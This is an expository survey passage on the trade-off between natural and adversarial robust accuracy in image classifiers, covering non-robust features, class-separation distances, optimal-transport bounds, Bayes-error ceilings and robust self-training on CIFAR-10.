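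With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% natural accuracy the bound is also 95%. The rule that uses only the strong feature $x_1$ reaches this bound, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

The Bayes account covers this case because the Bayes classifier itself relies on the fragile features. It weighs the evidence from all the features, and most of it comes from the weak ones. In the example with 10,000 weak features, its natural accuracy is about 99.95%, but the shift reduces its accuracy to about 0.6%. The robust-optimal classifier's natural accuracy is almost five percentage points lower than the Bayes classifier's, and more data can't recover the difference. The theorem holds for every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about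 linear classifiers.

Unlike the stripes, the two classes here are far apart on average. The straight-line distance between their means is 6, which is six times the standard deviation of a weak feature. The attack still succeeds because changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each moves the input a straight-line distance of 6.

The theorem depends on $p$ being less than 1. If the strong feature always equalled the label, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect standard and robust accuracy. The choice of 95% was arbitrary, so we can't use this example to predict the size of the trade-off for photographs. The normal distributions also overlap, so no gap separates the two classes.

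### Weak features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens, with each pixel as a feature. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the radius. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker pixels, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. But a linear classifier can't combine pixels into more robust features, such as the shape of a stroke, so the result may not carry over to deep networks.

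On CIFAR-10, their deep network had a natural accuracy of 92.20% after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.64% at a radius of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. The feature account and other explanations all predict this decline; in the feature account, it occurs because a larger radius makes more features fragile. Training on equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images at 8/255 raised natural accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

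### Training sets that look mislabelled

A more direct test came from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They called a feature useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the allowed radius. Nobody can list the features that a deep network uses, so they built a training set in which only the non-robust ones could help:

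1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, pick a target class at random.
3. Use PGD to change the image, by at most 0.5 in straight-line distance, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class.

A truck with the label "frog" still looks like a truck, so to a person the whole set appears mislabelled. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set, and it reached 63.3% accuracy on the original test images with their correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, so the network must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

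A possible flaw is that the perturbations add faint but robust traces of the target class. A second version therefore always used the next class in the list as the target. A network relying on the visible content would now consistently give the wrong answer, but accuracy on the original test set was still 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%. The effect therefore depends on perturbations from a network that uses fragile features.

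The result has held up in later work. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 versions and obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used random targets on five sets of medical images. Accuracy was well above chance on all five. On a set of tissue images, for example, it was 59.24%, compared with 11% for guessing.

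Some successful attacks don't use such features. Crawford and colleagues also made perturbations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way. Networks trained on these perturbations learned almost nothing, with accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8% in the two versions. Such network-specific weaknesses accounted for about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 3/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255, the usual benchmark radius. At that radius, attacks on ordinary networks therefore work almost entirely through features that other networks also use.

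### Can a training set contain only robust features?

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed it until it produced nearly the same activations as the first image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the changed image the first image's label. They then trained a new network on this "robust set" without any attacks. As a control, they built a second set with the same procedure but used an ordinary network. The radii below are in the ℓ2 norm, so they aren't comparable with 8/255.

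| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images produced some robustness, but much less than adversarial training. The shortfall was larger when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. Their network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% against perturbations of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training reached 61.6%. Most of the attacks that succeeded against it at 8/255 also affected other networks trained on the robust set, which suggests that the network had learned fragile features again. The procedure therefore doesn't cleanly separate robust features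 from fragile ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether fragile features are useful. They used the same kinds of training sets for three methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden patches, and then trained a simple classifier on what each method had learned. In the worst case across these methods and ordinary training with labels, the non-robust version of CIFAR-10 gave 31% of the accuracy that the original images gave, compared with 79% for the robust version. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This matters for what networks learn about images in general, but it doesn't weaken the explanation of the trade-off much, because that explanation only requires fragile features to help classifiers trained with labels, and researchers usually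 measure the trade-off on those classifiers.

### Do fragile features have to cost accuracy?

These experiments show that ordinary networks use fragile features, but not that a robust classifier must be less accurate. That would be true only if robust features could not replace the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which they can. Both coordinates help to predict the label, and ordinary training finds a boundary that is perfectly accurate but fragile. Adversarial training stops the classifier from using the fragile coordinate, and the resulting boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

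In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature can't replace the weak ones because it is wrong 5% of the time. Nobody knows the corresponding error rate for the robust features in photographs. The adversarially trained network in the table reached 90.83% natural accuracy, but a better training method might get more from those features.

Fragile features can also mislead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the robust one wrong on 10.0% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.28%, so the ordinary network was about 5.7 points more accurate. Filtering out fine detail let the ordinary network correctly classify 31.8% of the images that only the robust one had got right. Some of this would happen with any two networks, because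 separately trained networks disagree on difficult images, and changing an image that a network already gets wrong cannot lower its accuracy. The comparison still suggests that the accuracy gap is the net result of gains and losses from robust training.

In medical images, fragile features were useful mainly when the test images resembled the training images. When Mouton and colleagues used TRADES to discourage these features, accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on the original tissue test images, but rose from 24.89% to 45.78% on versions of the same images with blur, noise and other distortions. Four of the five datasets showed this pattern.

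### Robustness against simplicity

Nakkiran (2019) replied to Tsipras and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. Humans appear to classify images robustly, so Nakkiran assumed that accurate and robust classifiers exist, and suggested that current ones may be too simple. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated the point about humans, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people don't use the fragile features.

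Nakkiran's first example resembles theirs but has no strong feature. Each of $n$ features equals the label $y$ with probability 51% and $-y$ with probability 49%. With 40,000 features, their average has a mean of $0.02y$ and a standard deviation of 0.005, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker with ε = 1/2 can shift the mean to $-0.48y$ and reverse the prediction.

Linear classifiers can't avoid the trade-off here. Using more features makes them more accurate but gives the attacker more to change. For classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proved that

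$$1 - R_{\text{rob}} \le (R_{\text{nat}})^{\gamma}$$

for some constant $\gamma > 0$, so robust accuracy goes to zero as natural error does. A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem by first rounding every feature to +1 or −1, whichever is closer. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so at ε = 1/2 the classifier's robust error equals its tiny natural error.

Rounding works because an altered value such as 0.5 never occurs in the original data, so the classifier can detect the change and reverse it. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the altered weak features follow exactly the same distribution as in the other class, so no preprocessing can recover the original values. Photographs are closer to the rounding example if an attack leaves traces that a better classifier could remove, and closer to the Tsipras dataset otherwise.

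In the second example, the extra complexity is enormous. The input contains a string of random bits, and the label is a function of those bits that takes exponential time to compute. One further feature contains the label itself, scaled down to size ε. An ordinary classifier can avoid all mistakes by reading this feature, but an attacker can erase it. The bits can still be read after the attack, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, but it has to compute the function. Any classifier that runs in a feasible time does hardly better than guessing under attack. In practice, the trade-off is therefore as unavoidable as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

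Both of Nakkiran's examples are artificial, and the evidence from real images is indirect. Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks do better under adversarial training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that networks biased towards more complex functions were more robust to most gradient-based attacks. But a bias towards simpler functions could improve robustness to an attack that used only output scores. Gradient masking could also produce this pattern, so the result is weak support for Nakkiran's hypothesis.

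A large enough network may also fail to learn the robust solution. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes artificial data with simple and complex features, where perfect robustness at larger radii requires both. Adversarial training at those radii produced networks with 50% natural and robust accuracy, no better than guessing. At smaller radii, where the simple features were enough, the networks became robust but ignored the complex features.

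## Are the classes in image datasets close enough for a Bayes explanation?

The Bayes account depends on how close images of different classes are. If every image were more than 2ε from every image of another class, a boundary could run between the classes without coming within ε of any image. The most accurate classifier could then also be the most robust. These distances are easy to measure, at least for the images in a dataset.

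### Distances between images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between classes in four datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes taken from ImageNet). For each training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label and recorded the ℓ∞ distance between the two. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

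| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε. In the closest CIFAR-10 training pair, at least one pixel value differs by 54 steps on the 0–255 scale. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps in both images can reduce that difference by at most 16 steps.

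Yang and colleagues excluded three of SVHN's 73,257 training images from their figures because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet they excluded three images that appeared both as a cat and as a dog, and two very noisy ones. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between classes would be zero in both datasets. Removing them seems reasonable, since no classifier can be right about both copies, and so few images hardly affect accuracy.

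### A perfect classifier for separated classes

A data distribution is r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues proved that such a distribution has a classifier with perfect natural accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class.

For the proof, let $d_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the closest possible input of class $i$. Take an input $x$ of class $y$, and let the attacker move it to $x'$, at most $r$ away. Because $x$ itself belongs to class $y$,

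$$d_y(x') \le \|x' - x\| \le r$$

Any input $z$ of another class $j$ is at least $2r$ from $x$, so the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x' - z\| \ge \|x - z\| - \|x - x'\| \ge 2r - r = r$$

Hence $d_j(x') \ge r$, and no other class is closer to $x'$ than the correct one. A tie is possible only if the attacker uses the full radius $r$, so the prediction does not change at any smaller radius.

The classifier is also smooth. Yang and colleagues divided each distance by $r$ to get a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. At an unaltered input, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by $r$ changes each score by at most 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score or ties for it. A function whose rate of change is limited in this way around the data is called locally Lipschitz. A network could therefore,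 in principle, be perfectly robust if its scores changed slowly enough around each image.

If CIFAR-10's classes are as far apart as their training images, then r is 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. A Bayes classifier with its boundary midway between the classes would then have no boundary error, so the Bayes account would predict no trade-off.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a real network can represent such a boundary. They trained a wide residual network with access to the CIFAR-10 test images, which is normally forbidden, and it reached 100.00% natural accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031. A standard architecture can therefore express a robust solution for these images, but the result is not evidence about images the network has never seen. When the networks had no access to the test images, the trade-off returned, which Yang and colleagues attributed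 to training methods that generalise poorly.

### What a sample of images can't show

The theorem covers every image that could occur, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that close pairs must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. They don't claim that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the whole distribution.

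That inference is sound in a narrow sense. If more than about 0.03% of new CIFAR-10 images lay within 2ε of a differently labelled training image, a test set of 10,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. But a class includes far more images than the training set does, so an image may be much closer to some possible member of another class than to any training example of that class.

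In a control experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and the smallest distance from a test image to a training image fell from 0.220 to 0.098. Both are well above 0.062, so the dataset still passes the test for separation, even though no classifier can do better than guessing on new images when the labels are random.

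Yang and colleagues point out that the minimum distances were larger with the true labels than with random ones, which suggests that the very closest pairs of images usually belong to the same class. But the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image was almost the same, at 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Two separate photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of their 3,072 values, whatever they show, and one large difference is enough to make the ℓ∞ distance large.

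The same weakness affects Yang and colleagues' reply to Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that the trade-off is unavoidable in an artificial dataset with one strong feature and many weak ones. Yang and colleagues objected that this distribution isn't r-separated, whereas the classes in real image datasets are, at distances far larger than the usual perturbation radii.

But a sample from the artificial dataset would look separated too. The earlier example has 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.03 and ε = 0.06. In each one, two inputs with opposite labels differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so over 10,000 features at least one difference is almost certain to be large. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4.4 apart, which is more than 70 times ε. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore find wide separation in a dataset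 where no classifier can have both 99% natural accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

The attack on this dataset only has to make an input look typical of the other class, not turn it into another input from the sample. So distances between individual images don't show whether photographs are vulnerable in the same way. Checking whether people still recognise photographs after an attack would be more informative, because anyone who does is classifying those images robustly.

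### Pairing images across classes

A related method calculates the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on a given set of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) developed it in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Pydi and Jog (2019) also developed it in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, where they gave a simpler proof of the main result.

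As in the striped example, no classifier can be robustly correct on both of two inputs that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 10 separate cat–dog pairs are this close. Every classifier then fails under attack on at least 10 of the 200 images, so its robust error is at least 5%.

To get the strongest bound, one looks for the pairing with as many close pairs as possible. For two equally common classes, with $X_0$ drawn from one and $X_1$ from the other,

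$$R^*_{\text{rob}} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \min_{\text{pairings}} \Pr\big[\,\|X_0 - X_1\| > 2\varepsilon\,\big]\Big)$$

This is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, moving an image by 2ε or less has cost 0, and moving it further has cost 1. The formula is an equality because some classifier always reaches the bound. For finite datasets, as Bhagoji and colleagues note, the result is essentially a classical theorem about matchings between two groups. At ε = 0, only identical inputs can form close pairs, and the formula gives the Bayes error.

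Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, computed the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs more than 2ε apart, and used a standard matching algorithm to find the best pairing. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, more than six times the usual radius. Pydi and Jog compared cats with dogs and found a bound of zero at radii as high as 40/255, or about 0.157.

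These zeros follow from the distances between images. The bound can rise above zero only if some pair of images from different classes is within 2ε of each other. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, so the bound is zero for every pair of classes at any radius below 0.106. Yang and colleagues cite the transport results as further evidence against an inevitable trade-off, but at the usual radii those results are the same observation in another form. They also have the same limitation, and Pydi and Jog warn that the bound for the true distributions may not be zero.

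Pydi and Jog also showed how much the answer depends on what lies between the images. They replaced each image with a cloud of normally distributed points, which is like training on many noisy copies of it. The standard deviation was half the average distance between images of the two classes. For an attacker with a radius of 3 in the ℓ2 norm, this noise alone raised the lower bound on robust error from zero to 25%.

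The bounds are more useful for showing how far trained networks fall short on a fixed set of images. Bhagoji and colleagues found that adversarial training on two CIFAR-10 classes stopped converging at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. For cats and dogs, Pydi and Jog's bound is still zero at twice that radius. Pairs of images that are too close together therefore can't explain why training fails to converge at such a small radius.

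### Does robustness raise the Bayes error?

Zhang and Sun defend the Bayes account with a different argument. They model the demand for robustness by spreading each example's label evenly over the region within ε of the example. This replaces each class density $p_k$ with the convolution $p_k * v$, where $v$ is a uniform density over the permitted changes, so the new density at a point is the average of the old density within ε of that point.

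Blurring can never lower the Bayes error. The accuracy of the Bayes classifier is the integral of the highest class density at each point. The largest of several averages is at most the average of the largest values, which gives

$$\int \max_k\,(p_k * v) \;\le\; \int (\max_k p_k) * v \;=\; \int \max_k p_k$$

The left side is the Bayes accuracy after blurring, and the right side is the Bayes accuracy before it. The last step holds because averaging spreads a density out without changing its total.

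The blurred distribution describes inputs with random noise, whereas an attacker picks the worst change for each input. The worst change does at least as much damage as a random one, so no classifier can have a robust error below the Bayes error of the blurred distribution. Zhang and Sun's conclusion that training for certified robustness fits a classifier to the blurred distribution instead of the original goes too far, because the attacker's changes are not random.

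On Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents, Zhang and Sun found that blurring at ε = 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, another two-dimensional dataset whose densities change more abruptly, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%. The higher errors are for noisy inputs, so the increases don't directly measure the loss of natural accuracy. On Moons, certified training lowered a small network's natural accuracy from 91.23% to 89.66% and raised its certified robust accuracy from about 80% to 84.24%.

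The classes in Moons overlap even before blurring. If two classes are more than 2ε apart, their blurred densities don't overlap, and the Bayes error remains zero. The blurring argument is therefore consistent with the theorem about r-separated classes. The disagreement is over whether the classes of real photographs overlap before blurring.

### Labels that people disagree on

Zhang and Sun argue that the classes are close enough, because taking and compressing a photograph destroys information about what was in front of the camera. As evidence they cite CIFAR-10H, a project in which human annotators relabelled CIFAR-10 images. More than a third of the images received more than one label.

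This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one careless answer is enough to put an image in the disputed third, even if everyone else agrees. The official labels also can't be very uncertain on average, since an ordinary network predicts 95.29% of them correctly on the test set. Zhang and Sun's own estimates of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, are between 3.1% and 5.2%.

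Ambiguous labels also don't necessarily cause a trade-off. In Suggala and colleagues' example of two separated squares, every label was uncertain, but robust training didn't reduce natural accuracy at radii up to half the gap between the squares. Natural and robust accuracy conflict only if the most probable class changes within ε of an image. CIFAR-10H has labels for the original photographs only, so it can't be used to measure how often that happens.

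Ambiguity would matter more under a stricter definition that Zhang and Sun also consider, in which a classifier is never robust at an input that could have more than one label. If a third of CIFAR-10 images were truly ambiguous, robust accuracy could be no higher than about two thirds. But this definition is too demanding to be useful when classes overlap. On Moons, it reduced the certified network's robust accuracy from 84.24% to almost zero. Benchmarks use the ordinary fixed-radius definition.

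### The 67.49% ceiling

Zhang and Sun used the ordinary definition to calculate an upper limit on any classifier's certified robust accuracy. The limit is 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They found this consistent with progress in certified training, where the best result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. But certified accuracy counts only images for which a proof succeeds, so it can stay below 67.49% even if a network's true robust accuracy is higher.

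Networks trained against attacks are a harder test of the ceiling, which is supposed to hold for every classifier, whatever its training data. One later network has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the ceiling's radius of 2/255. Its true robust accuracy must be at least as high at 2/255 as at 8/255, because every change allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one.

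The result isn't a strict refutation, because attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The ceiling could still be correct if AutoAttack had missed a successful change of 2/255 or less on at least 7.8% of the test images. That is unlikely, because its four attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, four times as much, and still found no successful change on those images.

The ceiling itself relies on a much more doubtful step, which is estimating the class densities of photographs. Zhang and Sun did this with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each example and adds the bumps up. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so nearly all of that space is empty, and the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap. Pydi and Jog's clouds of noise had the same effect when they raised a bound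 from zero to 25%. Zhang and Sun also estimated the original Bayes error of CIFAR-10 with a different method, so the gap between that error and the ceiling partly reflects the change of method.

### A formula that counts the attack twice

The formula for the ceiling has a problem of its own, which shows up even when the densities are known exactly. Let $q(x)$ be the density of the blurred inputs and $q(k \mid x)$ the probability of class $k$ after blurring. The formula gives the lowest possible robust error as

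$$\zeta = \int_{K} q(x)\,dx + \int_{\text{outside } K} \big(1 - \max_k q(k \mid x)\big)\,q(x)\,dx$$

and the ceiling is $1 - \zeta$. The set $K$ is a zone around the boundary where the formula treats every input as a failure. To find it, one gives each blurred input its most probable class, blurs the result a second time, and collects all the points where the classes now overlap. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, restate the formula as the exact minimum of robust error.

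In a simple example, two equally common classes lie on a line, each spread evenly over an interval of width $w$, where $w$ is at least 2ε. The first class ends at 0 and the second begins at 2.2ε. A threshold at 1.1ε is more than ε from every input, so no attack succeeds and the lowest possible robust error is zero.

The formula gives a different answer:

1. The first blurring extends each class by ε. The first class now ends at ε and the second begins at 1.2ε, so they still don't overlap, and the Bayes error is still zero.
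2. The second blurring extends each class by another ε. The first class now reaches 2ε and the second begins at 0.2ε, so $K$ runs from 0.2ε to 2ε.
3. The formula counts all the once-blurred inputs in $K$ as errors. Those from the first class lie between 0.2ε and ε, where their density is $(\varepsilon - x)/(4\varepsilon w)$. Their total probability is

$$\int_{0.2\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} \frac{\varepsilon - x}{4\varepsilon w}\,dx = \frac{(0.8\varepsilon)^2}{8\varepsilon w} = 0.08\,\frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

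4. By symmetry the second class contributes the same amount, so $\zeta = 0.16\,\varepsilon/w$.

With $w = 2\varepsilon$, the formula gives a minimum robust error of 8%, and so a maximum robust accuracy of 92%, but the threshold at 1.1ε has a robust accuracy of 100%. The formula is wrong because it counts the attack twice. The first blurring already moves the inputs by up to ε, and the formula then requires a further margin of ε around the moved inputs. In this example, it gives a positive error for any gap between 2ε and 3ε, where the true minimum is zero. The simpler bound, the Bayes error after a single blurring, correctly gives zero.

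However, this flaw can't be the main reason for the low ceiling on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255, the closest training images from different classes are about 27ε apart, and two blurrings extend each image's region by only 2ε in every direction. If the formula were applied directly to the training images, the regions of different classes wouldn't overlap and the error would be zero. The estimated error of 32.51% therefore depends on the probability that kernel density estimation adds between the images.

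## Does limited training data produce the trade-off?

CIFAR-10's training images are far enough apart for a classifier to be accurate and robust on all of them. Such a classifier may also exist for new images, and 50,000 examples may be too few for training to find it. If so, the trade-off should shrink as datasets grow, but the Bayes account predicts that some of the trade-off would remain with any number of images.

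### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally common classes whose inputs have $d$ features. The class means are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, where a typical feature of $\mu$ has size 1, and every feature has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results:

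$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of $\hat w^\top x$.

Suppose that $d$ is 10,000, $\sigma$ is 5 and every entry of $\mu$ is +1 or −1. After one training example, each entry of $\hat w$ is off by about 5, five times its true size. These errors are random and largely cancel when the classifier sums over 10,000 features, so the natural error is below 0.01%. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 1/4 moves every input feature against the sign of its weight in $\hat w$, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute values in $\hat w$. The errors add up in that sum rather than cancel, and the robust error is about 53%. After ten examples, the entries of $\hat w$ are off by about 1.6, and the robust error is almost zero.

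In general, averaging $n$ examples reduces the errors in $\hat w$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so they cost the classifier roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ under attack. The score itself is about $d$, so the attack stops working once $n$ is well above $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$ and proved that

- one example is enough for a natural error of 1%, whatever the dimension;
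- a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, for ε up to 1/4;
- with fewer than a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing under attack.

The lower bound holds because the best estimate of $\mu$ from a few noisy examples is small. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε in magnitude, an attacker can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones, and the training examples then provide no way to tell the two classes apart. In the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker could reverse the true means of the weak features. Here most of the true means are too large to reverse, and the attacker removes only the learner's estimate of them.

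The amount of training data needed for robustness depends on the type of data. If every feature is +1 or −1, rounding undoes the attack, as in Nakkiran's example, and one training example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar step to networks for handwritten digits, which then needed far fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference.

These theorems explain low robust accuracy, but not why robust training lowers natural accuracy. In the Gaussian example, the same average works for both natural and robust classification, and more data improves both kinds of accuracy.

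### How correct examples can raise natural error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed how a shortage of data can also reduce natural accuracy. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, and measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. In their setting, the true function is linear, its values contain no noise, and no permitted perturbation changes them, so a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution exists.

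With too few examples, many linear functions fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm solution is the one whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. It serves as a simple model of the solutions that training tends to find in large networks, which can also fit their training data in many ways.

Raghunathan and colleagues give a three-dimensional example. With one choice of numbers, the true function is $x_1 + x_3$, so its weights are (1, 0, 1). The input coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variance 1 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$. The attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to any input, which leaves the true value unchanged.

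1. Ordinary training sees one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with value 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). The prediction leaves out $x_1$, so the natural error is 1.
2. Robust training adds the attacked input (1, 1, 0), also with value 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest way to do this is to make both 1/2. The prediction is off by $\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, which gives a natural error of $\tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(4) = 1.25$.

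The added example is correct, and it brings the weights closer to the true ones. But it also puts weight on $x_2$, which has no effect on the true value and varies more than $x_1$. For true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, and variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the natural error rises exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

Here the two sides are 4 and 3. If all coordinates had the same variance, adding correct examples could never raise the natural error. The harm comes from a mismatch between the solutions that training tends to produce and the directions in which the inputs vary.

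More data removes the problem. A second training example, (0, 1, 0) with value 0, would fix the second weight at 0, and the attacked example would then fix the first at 1. In general, adding perturbed examples does no harm once the training data determine every weight.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in natural error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. They inferred that it might disappear with infinite data. This is an extrapolation, since the gap was still about eight percentage points with all 50,000 images.

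### Robust self-training

Labelled images are expensive, but a robust classifier can also learn from unlabelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into one part for accuracy, which requires labels, and one for the stability of predictions under attack, which does not.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this idea in robust self-training:

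1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new classifier robustly on both sets.

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, all the additional examples needed for robustness can provably be unlabelled. A first classifier, trained on labelled examples, assigns labels to the unlabelled ones. It needs only enough training labels to be reasonably accurate, because its mistakes shrink the label-weighted average of many unlabelled examples without changing the direction of that average much.

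For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training with unlimited unlabelled inputs removes the trade-off. The method considers only functions that fit the labelled data and whose predictions don't change under attack, and it picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary solution's. In the example, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the method minimises $w_1^2 + 4w_2^2$, which gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The robust errors below are for normally distributed inputs.

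| Method | Weights | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| With attacked example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Robust self-training | (0.8, 0.2, 1) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The proof is a case of Pythagoras' theorem. Let the squared distance between two functions be the average squared difference between their predictions on natural inputs. The true function is one of the permitted functions, and robust self-training picks the permitted function nearest to the ordinary solution. The lines from this function to the ordinary solution and to the true function therefore meet at a right angle:

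$$\underbrace{1.0}_{\text{ordinary to true}} = \underbrace{0.8}_{\text{ordinary to self-trained}} + \underbrace{0.2}_{\text{self-trained to true}}$$

The natural error is therefore no higher than the ordinary solution's. The robust error equals the natural error because attacks don't change the predictions. The unlabelled inputs matter because they show how much each coordinate varies, which the minimum-norm solution ignores.

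Photographs don't meet these assumptions, but the method also helped on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They used TRADES for the robust training step, and Raghunathan and colleagues later tried adversarial training as well. The robust accuracies were measured with gradient attacks at 8/255, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracies.

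| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
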